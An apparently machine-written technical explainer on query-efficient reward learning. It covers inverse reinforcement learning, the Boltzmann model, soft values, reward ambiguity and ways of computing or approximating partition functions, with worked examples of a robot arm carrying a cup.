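# Query-efficient reward learning: inferring rewards without costly partition functions or repeated reinforcement learning

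## Basic concepts of reward inference

Reward inference is the task of estimating what a person or other agent is trying to achieve from evidence of their behaviour, such as demonstrations, corrections or choices between alternatives. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. Reward inference is studied mainly in robotics and machine learning, where many programs can optimise a reward but good rewards are hard to write by hand. Reward inference from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

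*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) uses a typical example, a robot arm that has to learn how to carry a cup. A person physically guides the arm through the motion. At every moment the robot can record a state (the positions of its joints and the pose of the cup) and an action (the velocity of its joints). It also has a model of the dynamics, so it can predict which state follows from an action, but it doesn't know the reward. A common choice is to write the reward as a weighted sum, $r_\theta(s) = \theta \cdot f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists measurable features of the state, such as the cup's distance from the table and its orientation, and $\theta$ lists how much each feature matters. The robot can then infer what the person wants by estimating the few numbers in $\theta$.

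The recording alone doesn't determine those numbers. Keeping a cup upright and close to the table fits a person who worries about spills, but it fits equally well a person who worries about breakage and happens to hold cups upright.

### The forward problem and its reverse

The standard formal framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

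A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Two functions summarise how good a policy is. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Each determines the other:

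$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Reinforcement learning is the forward problem of finding a policy that maximises expected return for a given reward. An optimal policy has the value functions $Q^*$ and $V^*$, with $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. If the dynamics are known, a planning algorithm can compute these without acting in the environment. Otherwise, the agent has to learn by acting and observing the results, often for a very large number of steps.

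Whereas reinforcement learning learns behaviour from a given reward, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They proposed using it to teach a machine a skill and to find out what a natural system is optimising. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem more formally as finding the reward that best explains a set of expert trajectories, given an MDP without its reward function.

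Behaviour cloning avoids inferring a reward by using supervised learning to train a policy that reproduces the expert's action in each state. It is simple and often good enough, but Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that small errors accumulate and carry the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy. In their example of driving across a city, a cloned policy may have learned to turn right at one particular intersection and can fail at an unfamiliar one, while a learner that has inferred the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan its own route. A reward can also serve as a target for further optimisation. Arora and Doshi describe a project in which researchers learned a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used reinforcement learning on that reward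 to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. If the reward is a short list of weights, an engineer can also read it and correct mistakes, such as a wrong sign on the weight for spilling, though most of this advantage is lost when the reward is a large neural network. Writing the reward by hand would offer the same benefits, but Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a badly crafted reward invites reward hacking, where the agent collects reward in ways the designer never intended.

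### The Boltzmann model

"Best explains" needs a model of how a reward gives rise to behaviour. Assuming that the person is perfect won't do, since nobody who guides an arm by hand controls every joint exactly. Most methods assume instead that people are noisily rational: they can do anything, but better options are exponentially more likely. This is the Boltzmann model. Applied to whole trajectories it reads

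$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R_\theta(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory and $Z(\theta)$, the partition function, adds up the numerator over every trajectory the person could have produced, so that the probabilities sum to one. When the dynamics are random, the numerator also carries the probability of the transitions that occurred.

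The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$, every trajectory is equally likely and a demonstration carries no information. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, the probability of any suboptimal trajectory approaches zero. Hoegerman and Losey reduce the cup task to a single number, the angle $s$ of the cup between 0 (horizontal) and $\pi/2$ (vertical), and give a person who wants it horizontal the reward $-5(s+1)$. The model puts 17% of the probability within 0.2 radians of horizontal when $\beta = 0.1$, about 63% when $\beta = 1$, and almost 100% when $\beta = 10$, compared with 13% by chance. Since $\beta$ and the reward enter the formula only as a product, it predicts the same behavior for a careful person with mild preferences as for a careless person with strong ones. Designers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, and the scale of the inferred reward depends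 on that choice.

The model also has a version for single actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the Boltzmann-rational policy through the advantage $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, but $V^*(s)$ is the same for every action and cancels, which leaves

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

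Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used this form for Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single estimate. The denominator sums over the actions available in one state, a far smaller set than all trajectories. The difficulty is now computing $Q^*$, which requires solving the forward problem for each candidate reward.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this exponential form by assuming that a person settles for a good-enough expected reward. Many distributions over choices would meet that standard. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses. The more shortfall in expected reward the person tolerates, the lower $\beta$ is, and a negative $\beta$ describes someone who seeks out bad options.

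That argument justifies the model as a default when nothing else is known about the person. It doesn't show that people behave this way, and the model can fail in at least two known ways. First, it treats options of equal value as equally likely, so it can't represent a person who tilts the cup the same way on every left turn. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes an alternative that allows for such habits and that predicted human behaviour better in its experiments. It also points out that if a model can't account for what people do when the reward is known, inverting it for IRL can't be expected to recover the right reward. Second, the model can include options the person didn't have. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) considers a user who teleoperates an assistive arm and wants it to hold coffee upright. If the controls don't let the user keep the cup level, but the robot assumes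 that they do, it will interpret the tilt as a preference.

### Soft values

The two versions of the Boltzmann model can make different predictions. Suppose the arm can start by moving left, after which there is one way to set the cup down, or by moving right, after which there are two. Each of the three complete motions earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no discounting. Both opening moves have $Q^* = 1$, so the action version predicts that the person goes left half the time. The trajectory version gives each of the three equally good trajectories a probability of one third, so it predicts that the person goes left a third of the time.

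Soft values reconcile the two, by replacing the maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a \exp\big(\beta Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big].$$

In the example, with $\beta = 1$, the soft value after moving left is 1, and after moving right it is $\log(e + e) = 1 + \log 2$, or about 1.69. An agent that chooses in proportion to $\exp(Q_{\text{soft}})$ therefore goes right twice as often as left, just as the count of trajectories requires. This works in general when the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting: step-by-step choices with probability

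$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(\beta\,(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s))\big)$$

reproduce the trajectory model exactly. With random dynamics the match breaks down, because weighting whole trajectories by reward treats good luck as if the agent had chosen it, whereas $Q_{\text{soft}}$ averages over the next states that chance might bring.

The soft value of a state exceeds its best soft Q by at most $\log(\text{number of actions})/\beta$, so soft and ordinary values nearly coincide when $\beta$ is large. One can read the excess as a bonus for keeping options open. Skalse and colleagues call the resulting policy the maximal causal entropy policy because it maximises expected return plus an entropy term with weight $1/\beta$.

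### Reward ambiguity

Even unlimited data from a perfectly modelled expert would not pin down the reward. The crudest illustration is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal and any demonstration whatever counts as expert behaviour. A probabilistic model disposes of that particular answer (under a zero reward, a Boltzmann agent would act at random, and experts visibly don't). Shaping is harder to get rid of. Choose any function $\phi$ of the state and change the reward to

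$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

If $\phi$ is the height of the cup, for instance, the new reward adds a bonus when the arm lifts the cup and a penalty when the arm lowers it. In the discounted return along a trajectory, the $\gamma\phi(s')$ from each step cancels the $-\phi(s)$ from the next. If $\phi$ is zero in any final state, only $-\phi(s_0)$ remains, which is fixed before the arm moves. So $Q^*(s,a)$ becomes $Q^*(s,a) - \phi(s)$. Because this shifts the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, the best action and the Boltzmann probabilities don't change. Soft Q-values also shift by $-\phi(s)$.

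Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, the only other reward change guaranteed to preserve them is multiplication by a positive constant.

In IRL, demonstrations only partly determine the reward, and Skalse and colleagues worked out how far they do so for several kinds of data. Demonstrations from an expert who is Boltzmann-rational or follows the soft policy determine the reward up to shaping and, where an action can lead to several next states, up to redistributing reward among those states without changing its average. Demonstrations from a flawless expert reveal less, because they only show which actions are best. The frequency of a noisy expert's mistakes also shows how much worse each mistake is, provided the noise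 really is Boltzmann noise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions under entropy regularisation, and again finds the reward identifiable only up to shaping and changes in situations that the expert's policy has zero probability of producing.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on where the reward will be used. If the robot will work in the environment where it learned, the ambiguity is harmless because any reward in the ambiguous set gives an optimal policy. It can cause problems when the reward must transfer to a new environment, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows how this happens with shaping. The shaping formula holds under any dynamics, but only if $\phi(s')$ refers to the state that comes next. When a learner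 stores its reward by state and action alone, the shaping bonus for an action depends on the state to which that action used to lead. If the arm's gearing changes so that the same command produces a different motion, the old bonus stays attached to the command. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the expected reward of an action could take any value, and no amount of data from the old environment would rule any value out. Demonstrations from several environments can narrow the ambiguity.

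### Three kinds of query

Researchers often describe reward inference methods as efficient, which can mean that the methods need fewer solver calls, fewer environment queries or fewer human queries. A solver call is one run of planning or reinforcement learning that finds the best policy for one candidate reward. An environment query is one step of interaction with the real environment or a simulator. A human query is one demonstration, comparison or other answer from a person. Solver calls often require environment queries, because a solver without a model of the dynamics has to interact with the environment. But a method that plans with a good model can make thousands of solver calls and no environment queries.

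An example with invented but plausible numbers shows that solver calls, environment queries and human queries need not change together. An engineer has five demonstrations of the cup task and an IRL method that revises its reward 200 times, with a reinforcement learning run of 100,000 steps after each revision. This takes 200 solver calls, 20 million environment queries and five human queries. Suppose the engineer then collects 45 more demonstrations and clones a decent starting policy from them, so that each run needs only 10,000 steps. Environment queries drop to 2 million and human queries rise to 50, while solver calls stay at 200. Whether that is an improvement depends on the relative cost of simulator time and human time.

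*Basis for Intentions* (2022) uses reinforcement learning in advance to reduce the number of human queries needed later. Its algorithm, BASIS, first trains an agent on many tasks in a domain and keeps the successor features it learns, which predict the features an agent will accumulate under a policy. When an expert then demonstrates a new goal, the agent uses this knowledge to infer the reward from fewer than 100 trajectories. The initial training is more worthwhile for a robot that will learn many goals in the same domain than for one that will only carry cups.

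## Why reward inference needs partition functions and repeated reinforcement learning

The engineer in the cup example ran reinforcement learning 200 times because the Boltzmann model compares a demonstration with everything the person could have done instead, and the value of those alternatives changes with the reward. This comparison is why reward inference needs both the partition function and repeated solver calls, which are the same calculation in the simplest setting. The formulas below set $\beta = 1$ and omit discounting, except where $\gamma$ appears.

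### Optimality variables

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the trajectory model from a graphical model, a diagram of random variables with arrows showing what each one depends on. The diagram starts as a chain of states and actions, where each state depends on the previous state and action through the transition probabilities. The chain doesn't include a goal yet, and every action is equally likely.

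The reward enters through an extra variable at each time step, the optimality variable $O_t$, which is either 0 or 1:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp\big(r(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

A step with a reward of $-0.1$ has a 90% chance of counting as optimal, and a step with a reward of $-3$ has a 5% chance. Nobody observes these variables. They are a device for turning rewards into probabilities. To get purposeful behaviour out of the diagram, one assumes that $O_t = 1$ at every step and asks which trajectories are likely given that assumption. Bayes' rule gives

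$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) = \frac{q(\tau)\, \exp\big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\big)}{Z}, \qquad q(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories. This is the Boltzmann model again, with $q(\tau)$ carrying the part of a trajectory's probability that comes from the dynamics.

Since a probability can't exceed 1, the definition of $O_t$ requires rewards of zero or less. Levine points out that this doesn't restrict the choice of reward function, because one can subtract the largest reward from every reward, or treat $\exp(r)$ as a weight that need not be a probability. The examples below use weights.

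When rewards are non-positive, $Z$ divided by the number of possible action sequences is the probability that an agent acting at random would be optimal at every step. For most tasks worth demonstrating, this probability is tiny and comes almost entirely from a few good trajectories that a random agent would hardly ever find. Averaging over a limited number of random trajectories therefore gives a poor estimate of $Z$, so methods that estimate it by sampling have to choose their samples carefully.

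IRL infers the function that links known actions to $O_t$. Fitting this function means guessing it, working out which actions are likely under that guess, comparing them with the demonstrations, and repeating the process with a revised guess.

### The likelihood gradient

Ten years before that tutorial, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had arrived at the same distribution from another direction. They assumed a reward of the form $\theta \cdot f(s)$ and wrote $f_\tau$ for the features added up along a trajectory. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 that a learner whose expected feature totals match the expert's also earns the same expected reward, whatever $\theta$ is. But many distributions over trajectories match the totals. Ziebart and his coauthors picked the one with the highest entropy, since any other would favour some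 trajectories for reasons that the features don't support. For deterministic dynamics the answer is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

The best weights are then those that make the demonstrations most likely. If $\tilde f$ is the average of $f_\tau$ over the demonstrations, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta).$$

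The first term rewards weights under which the expert scores well. On its own it would be useless, because doubling a good set of weights would double the score, and doubling them again would do so again. The second term stops this by charging for every other trajectory that also scores well. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \sum_\tau f_\tau \exp(\theta \cdot f_\tau) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, f_\tau,$$

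which is the average feature total of trajectories drawn from the model itself. So

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid \theta)}\big[f_\tau\big].$$

The gradient is the expert's average features minus the average features of an agent following the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. If the expert's demonstrations have an average total tilt of 2 and the agent's average is 5, the gradient for tilt is $-3$, so the learner lowers the reward's weight on tilt. At the optimum, the two averages are equal.

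The expert's average is fixed, so the learner computes it once. The other average depends on $\theta$, and computing it requires how often the soft-optimal agent visits each state. Those frequencies depend on the agent's policy, which is computed from soft values under the current reward. Finding these values is a control problem that the learner must solve again whenever $\theta$ changes. Some optimisers also use the value of $L(\theta)$ to choose a step size, which requires computing $\log Z$ as well as its gradient.

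### The partition function as a soft value

Under deterministic dynamics, $\log Z$ is the soft value of the start state. To see why, set the soft value to zero after the last step and work backwards. With only one possible next state, $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ is just $r(s,a) + V_{\text{soft}}(s')$, so exponentiating the log-sum-exp at the start state gives

$$\exp V_{\text{soft}}(s_1) = \sum_{a_1} e^{r(s_1,a_1)} \exp V_{\text{soft}}(s_2) = \sum_{a_1} \sum_{a_2} e^{r(s_1,a_1) + r(s_2,a_2)} \exp V_{\text{soft}}(s_3) = \dots$$

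Each substitution adds one more action to the sum and one more reward to the exponent. After the last step, the sum has one term for every action sequence, each equal to the exponentiated return of its trajectory, and the total is $Z$.

A tree with two decisions is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the arm first goes left or right, then sets the cup down in one of two ways. The two trajectories on the left have returns of 1 and 2, and the two on the right have returns of 2 and 0. Adding up all four gives

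$$Z = e^1 + e^2 + e^2 + e^0 = e + 2e^2 + 1 \approx 18.50, \qquad \log Z \approx 2.918.$$

The backward pass starts with the soft values after the first move, which are $\log(e + e^2) \approx 2.313$ for left and $\log(e^2 + 1) \approx 2.127$ for right. At the start, the soft value is $\log(e^{2.313} + e^{2.127}) = \log(10.11 + 8.39) \approx 2.918$, the same number. The backward pass also gives the policy, in which the arm goes left with probability $10.11/18.50$, or about 55%.

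The tree also illustrates the gradient. With the return as the only feature and a weight of $\theta = 1$, the model's average for this feature is $(1 \cdot e + 4 \cdot e^2)/18.50 \approx 1.745$. If the expert's demonstrations all score 2, the gradient is about 0.255, so $\theta$ should rise. At $\theta = 2$ the sum has to be recomputed, which gives $Z = 117.6$ and a gradient of 0.080. The gradient never reaches zero for these demonstrations, because a Boltzmann agent with a finite weight still sometimes gets a lower return. If the expert had averaged 1.745 instead, the gradient would have been zero at $\theta = 1$ and the search would have stopped there.

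The identity explains why a method that avoids either partition functions or repeated reinforcement learning often avoids both. A planner that computes soft values also computes $\log Z$, and if we could evaluate $\log Z$ efficiently for every $\theta$, we could differentiate it to get the model's feature averages without planning. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises reward without an entropy term, doesn't give $\log Z$ exactly, but it comes close when the rewards are large.

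### What changes under random dynamics

With random dynamics, the backward pass that matches the trajectory model becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big].$$

The log of an average of exponentials lies close to the best outcome even when that outcome is unlikely. Suppose the arm can place the cup carefully for a certain return of 1, or swing it onto the table. The swing returns 5 one time in ten and $-5$ otherwise, so its expected return is $-4$. The trajectory model assigns it a value of $\log(0.1\,e^5 + 0.9\,e^{-5}) \approx 2.70$ and predicts that the person will swing 85% of the time. Changing the $-5$ to $-500$ leaves the 2.70 almost unchanged.

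Levine traces the problem to conditioning on every $O_t$ being 1. This changes the probabilities of the actions, as intended, but also those of the transitions, as if the agent could influence its luck. This distorts the reward that IRL infers. An expert who never swings the cup may only be afraid of a crash, but the crash penalty has almost no effect on the model's predictions, so fitting the expert's behavior requires lowering the reward for a successful swing or raising the reward for careful placement.

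The remedy is to fix the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the policy vary. The agent then maximises its expected return plus the entropy of its action probabilities in each state. Solving this backwards gives the soft values already defined, with an ordinary average over next states. The swing is now worth $-4$, and the agent chooses it less than 1% of the time. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced this version for IRL. It is "causal" because the entropy of each action depends only on what the agent has seen so far, not on the result of a later coin toss. Levine shows that the same algorithm follows from variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to work with by the closest one from a simpler family. Here, that family contains the distributions that keep the true transition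 probabilities.

The causal soft value of the start state is then a lower bound on the trajectory model's $\log Z$, rather than equal to it, because the average of $V$ over next states is never larger than the log of the average of $\exp V$. In the swing example, the soft value is 1.01 and $\log Z$ is 2.87. The causal model has a normaliser in every state, $\exp V_{\text{soft}}(s)$, instead of a single sum over trajectories. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is the sum of $Q_{\text{soft}}(s_t,a_t) - V_{\text{soft}}(s_t)$ along it. Computing these values still requires solving the control problem, so this saves no work. The gradient keeps its form when averaged over the random transitions in the demonstrations.

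The 2008 paper simplified its treatment of randomness by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same however chance turns out. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithm therefore computes only approximate gradients, which Ziebart confirmed to them. They present an exact algorithm and report that it learns rewards better. They also justify the trajectory model more cleanly for random dynamics, by showing that of all distributions that match the expert's features, it is the closest to what the dynamics would produce on their own. But the exact algorithm keeps the trajectory model's optimism, so the causal version is safer where chance matters and the expert can't control it.

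### Counting the cost

With 4 actions and 20 steps there are $4^{20}$ action sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. Dynamic programming avoids adding them up one at a time. Two trajectories that reach the same state at the same time have the same possible futures, so a backward pass can compute the value of that state once and reuse it. For 100 states, this takes $100 \times 4 \times 20 = 8{,}000$ operations if every action leads to a single next state, or 800,000 if an action can lead to any of the 100 states. The larger figure agrees with the formula for the amount of computation that Snoswell and colleagues derive. A forward pass of similar size then converts the policy into visit counts.

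A computer can easily handle either figure, even multiplied by 200 for 200 reward updates. The partition function is therefore no obstacle in a small, known environment, and methods for avoiding it are unnecessary there. But the computation grows with the number of states. An arm with seven joints, each divided into ten positions, has 10 million states, even without counting the pose of the cup or the speed of the joints.

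Ziebart and colleagues were already working near this limit in 2008. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions. From 12 weeks of GPS data on 25 taxi drivers, they extracted about 13,000 trips, then trained on roughly 1,850 of them and tested on 7,403. Each destination creates a slightly different MDP with its own partition function. To speed up the computation, they compared each trip with a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible route. This only approximated $Z$, even though the dynamics were simple enough to compute it exactly.

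Comparing the driver's route with all plausible routes improved prediction. On average, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. An action-level Boltzmann model of the kind used in Bayesian IRL reached 77.3%, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4%. The maximum-entropy model was only slightly better than the action-level model on this measure, but it gave a typical observed route almost three times the probability.

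In continuous spaces, the sum over actions becomes an integral and the states can't be listed in a table. Exact solutions exist in special cases, such as linear dynamics with quadratic rewards, where the soft-optimal policy is a Gaussian around a linear function of the state. Otherwise the learner has to approximate, usually by replacing dynamic programming with a reinforcement learning run that trains a neural network policy by trial and error. Each solver call then requires environment queries too. The resulting algorithm has two nested loops, an inner one that solves for a policy and an outer one that updates the reward. John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, which economists use to estimate people's preferences from their decisions over time, has the same structure.

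### Sampling rewards instead of climbing a gradient

Gradient ascent produces one set of weights, but different rewards can explain the same behavior, which is a reason to want more than one. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior distribution over rewards and update it on the expert's actions. They can't calculate the posterior directly, so they sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through candidate rewards that spends time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability.

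Their sampler, PolicyWalk, keeps a current reward and the best policy for it. At each step it changes the reward slightly and evaluates the old policy under the new reward. This is quick because a fixed policy's values are a linear function of the rewards. Then it checks whether any action now has a higher value than the policy's choice. If so, it runs policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm that usually needs only a few rounds when started from the old policy. Finally, it accepts or rejects the new reward based on how probable it is relative to the old one.

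Every proposed reward therefore requires some planning, even if the sampler rejects it. Starting from the old policy makes each solver call faster but doesn't reduce the number of rewards to check. Such a sampler may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times, according to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024). The 2007 paper proves that the random walk settles quickly, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states, but the proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as the number of states grows. Under that condition the log-likelihood can vary only by a bounded amount, so the guarantee covers posteriors that remain fairly close to the prior, not the sharper ones that informative demonstrations produce.

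The likelihood of the expert's actions has a normaliser that depends on the reward, but in their 2007 formulas Ramachandran and Amir absorb it into the constant in front of the posterior, as if it were the same for every reward. Adding 1 to the reward of every state doesn't change which actions are best, but it raises every $Q^*$ by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so without the normaliser the sampler would give the new reward a higher likelihood. Bajgar and colleagues keep the normaliser and divide by the sum over actions for each demonstrated action, which adds almost no computation once the solver has supplied $Q^*$.

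The situation is worse for a Bayesian who uses the trajectory model and can't solve the control problem exactly. The posterior after $n$ demonstrations is

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(D)} \cdot \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{i=1}^n R_\theta(\tau_i)\big)}{Z(\theta)^n}.$$

The posterior contains $p(D)$, a sum over all possible rewards, and $Z(\theta)$, a sum over all possible behaviours. Both are hard to compute, so statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable. Monte Carlo sampling was invented to avoid computing $p(D)$. The sampler only compares two rewards, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and $p(D)$ cancels because it is the same for both. $Z$ differs between them, so the comparison still contains the factor $(Z(\theta)/Z(\theta'))^n$.

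Leaving that factor out would push the sampler towards the largest weights that the prior allows. In the two-step tree, with a flat prior and ten demonstrations that each have a return of 2, the weight $\theta' = 2$ is about 4.5 times as probable as $\theta = 1$ when their partition functions, 117.6 and 18.50, are included. Without them, it would be $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as probable.

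### A variational bound with a reward node

Gui and Doshi (2023), in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid the sum by changing the diagram. In the tutorial's version, the reward is a fixed function implicit in the arrow from the state and action to $O_t$. Gui and Doshi make it a random variable $r_t$ with its own node. The state and action determine a distribution over $r_t$, and $r_t$ alone determines the probability that $O_t = 1$.

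This gives two ways to estimate whether a step was optimal. The first uses the state and action, with a classifier trained to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The second uses the reward. A good action may give up immediate reward for more later, so the method uses the advantage $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ rather than a single reward, and maps it to a number between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the reward function until the two estimates agree, measuring their disagreement by a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The objective also includes a term involving the variance of the reward.

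This procedure doesn't sum over trajectories, but it still requires a lot of computation. In every round, the learner runs its current policy in the environment, retrains the classifier on the new trajectories, updates the reward, and updates the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which also supplies the value function $V$. Gui and Doshi save time by updating the policy a little in each round instead of training it fully, but they still need to query the environment throughout.

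On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned policies nearly matched the expert, with an average return of 3,588 against 3,606. Adversarial IRL, an earlier method that also trains a classifier, averaged 2,612. On three simulated tasks in which a robot arm assists a person, the new method was the only one with a positive average return, but it scored far below the expert on two of them (11 against 68 for washing an arm, and 12 against 62 for scratching an itch). For each random seed, the researchers kept the model with the highest return, which inflates every method's results. The returns also come from the final policies, so they aren't evidence that the method needed fewer environment steps or that its rewards would transfer to a new environment.

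The theoretical claim is weaker than the title suggests. The derivation starts from the log-probability of the expert's trajectories and sums over both values of $O_t$. But the probabilities of $O_t = 0$ and $O_t = 1$ add up to 1, so the optimality variables drop out, leaving only the probability of the transitions and of the actions under a prior, neither of which depends on the reward. In maximum-entropy IRL the reward matters because one assumes $O_t = 1$ at every step, and that assumption introduces the partition function $Z$. The new bound avoids $Z$ by not making that assumption. The method then fits agreement between the reward and a classifier, which is a sensible training signal but differs from the likelihood of the demonstrations. Gui and Doshi note that they haven't established how tight the bound is, that the algorithm may not converge to the optimum, and that this kind of adversarial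 training tends to be unstable.

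## Approximating the partition function

In the two-step tree, leaving out $Z$ exaggerated the odds between two rewards by a factor of about a hundred million, but a robot arm can't compute $Z$ exactly. Hoegerman and Losey group the workarounds in earlier robotics research into three classes: ignoring $Z$, averaging over sampled trajectories, and keeping only the best trajectory. They compare all three on the cup example.

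### Three shortcuts on the cup example

The robot considers two rewards and starts out thinking them equally likely. Under the horizontal reward, $-5(s+1)$, the person wants the cup at $s = 0$. Under the vertical reward, $-(\pi/2 - s)$, the person wants it at $s = \pi/2$. The person then holds the cup at exactly 0, with $\beta = 1$. This demonstration scores $-5$ under the horizontal reward and $-\pi/2 \approx -1.57$ under the vertical one, and exponentiating gives 0.00674 and 0.208. The partition functions integrate the exponentiated reward over every angle:

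$$Z_{\text{hor}} = \int_0^{\pi/2} e^{-5(s+1)}\,ds \approx 0.00135, \qquad Z_{\text{ver}} = \int_0^{\pi/2} e^{-(\pi/2 - s)}\,ds \approx 0.792.$$

The robot's belief in the horizontal reward is its normalised score divided by the sum of both normalised scores.

| Normaliser | Horizontal score | Vertical score | Belief in horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact $Z$ | 0.00674 / 0.00135 ≈ 5.00 | 0.208 / 0.792 ≈ 0.262 | 5.00 / 5.26 ≈ 0.95 |
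| None | 0.00674 | 0.208 | 0.00674 / 0.215 ≈ 0.03 |
| Maximum | 0.00674 / 0.00674 = 1 | 0.208 / 1 = 0.208 | 1 / 1.208 ≈ 0.83 |

Without $Z$, when the robot sees a person hold the cup horizontally, it assigns a 97% probability to the person wanting it vertical. It would favour vertical after any demonstration, because the horizontal reward is never above $-5$ and the vertical reward is never below $-1.57$. Much of the error comes from the "+1" in the horizontal reward, which adds a constant penalty of 5 that only a normaliser can cancel. Dividing by the maximum removes this penalty, which accounts for the entire rise in the probability of the horizontal reward from 0.03 to 0.83.

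Ignoring $Z$ is exact when $Z$ doesn't depend on the reward parameters, since it then cancels from the comparison. For linear rewards with weight vectors of length 1, this happens when the feature totals of all possible trajectories are spread evenly in every direction around zero. Hoegerman and Losey conclude that the totals must form a sphere centred at zero, but a filled ball also works, and a sphere isn't enough if most trajectories are bunched on one side. Practical features such as distance from a table and angle of tilt don't meet either condition, because they are never negative and so their totals can't balance around zero.

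Averaging replaces the integral with $N$ trajectories drawn uniformly at random:

$$Z_{\text{mean}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \exp\big(\beta R_\theta(\tau_i)\big).$$

This average differs from $Z$ by a factor equal to the volume of the trajectory space, which is the same for every reward and cancels. The robot needs to know which trajectories are possible and what each would lead to, but it can reuse the same sample for every candidate reward without calling a solver. The estimate is less accurate when the demonstrator is reliable, meaning $\beta$ is high. At $\beta = 10$, about 63% of $Z_{\text{hor}}$ comes from angles below 0.02 radians, and ten random angles all miss that range 88% of the time. Hoegerman and Losey found that, with ten samples, averaging was more accurate than using the maximum at $\beta = 0.5$ but less accurate at $\beta = 5$. More demonstrations make errors in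 $Z$ worse, because the posterior contains $Z^n$. If the estimated ratio of two partition functions is off by 10%, the error grows to a factor of 2.6 with ten demonstrations.
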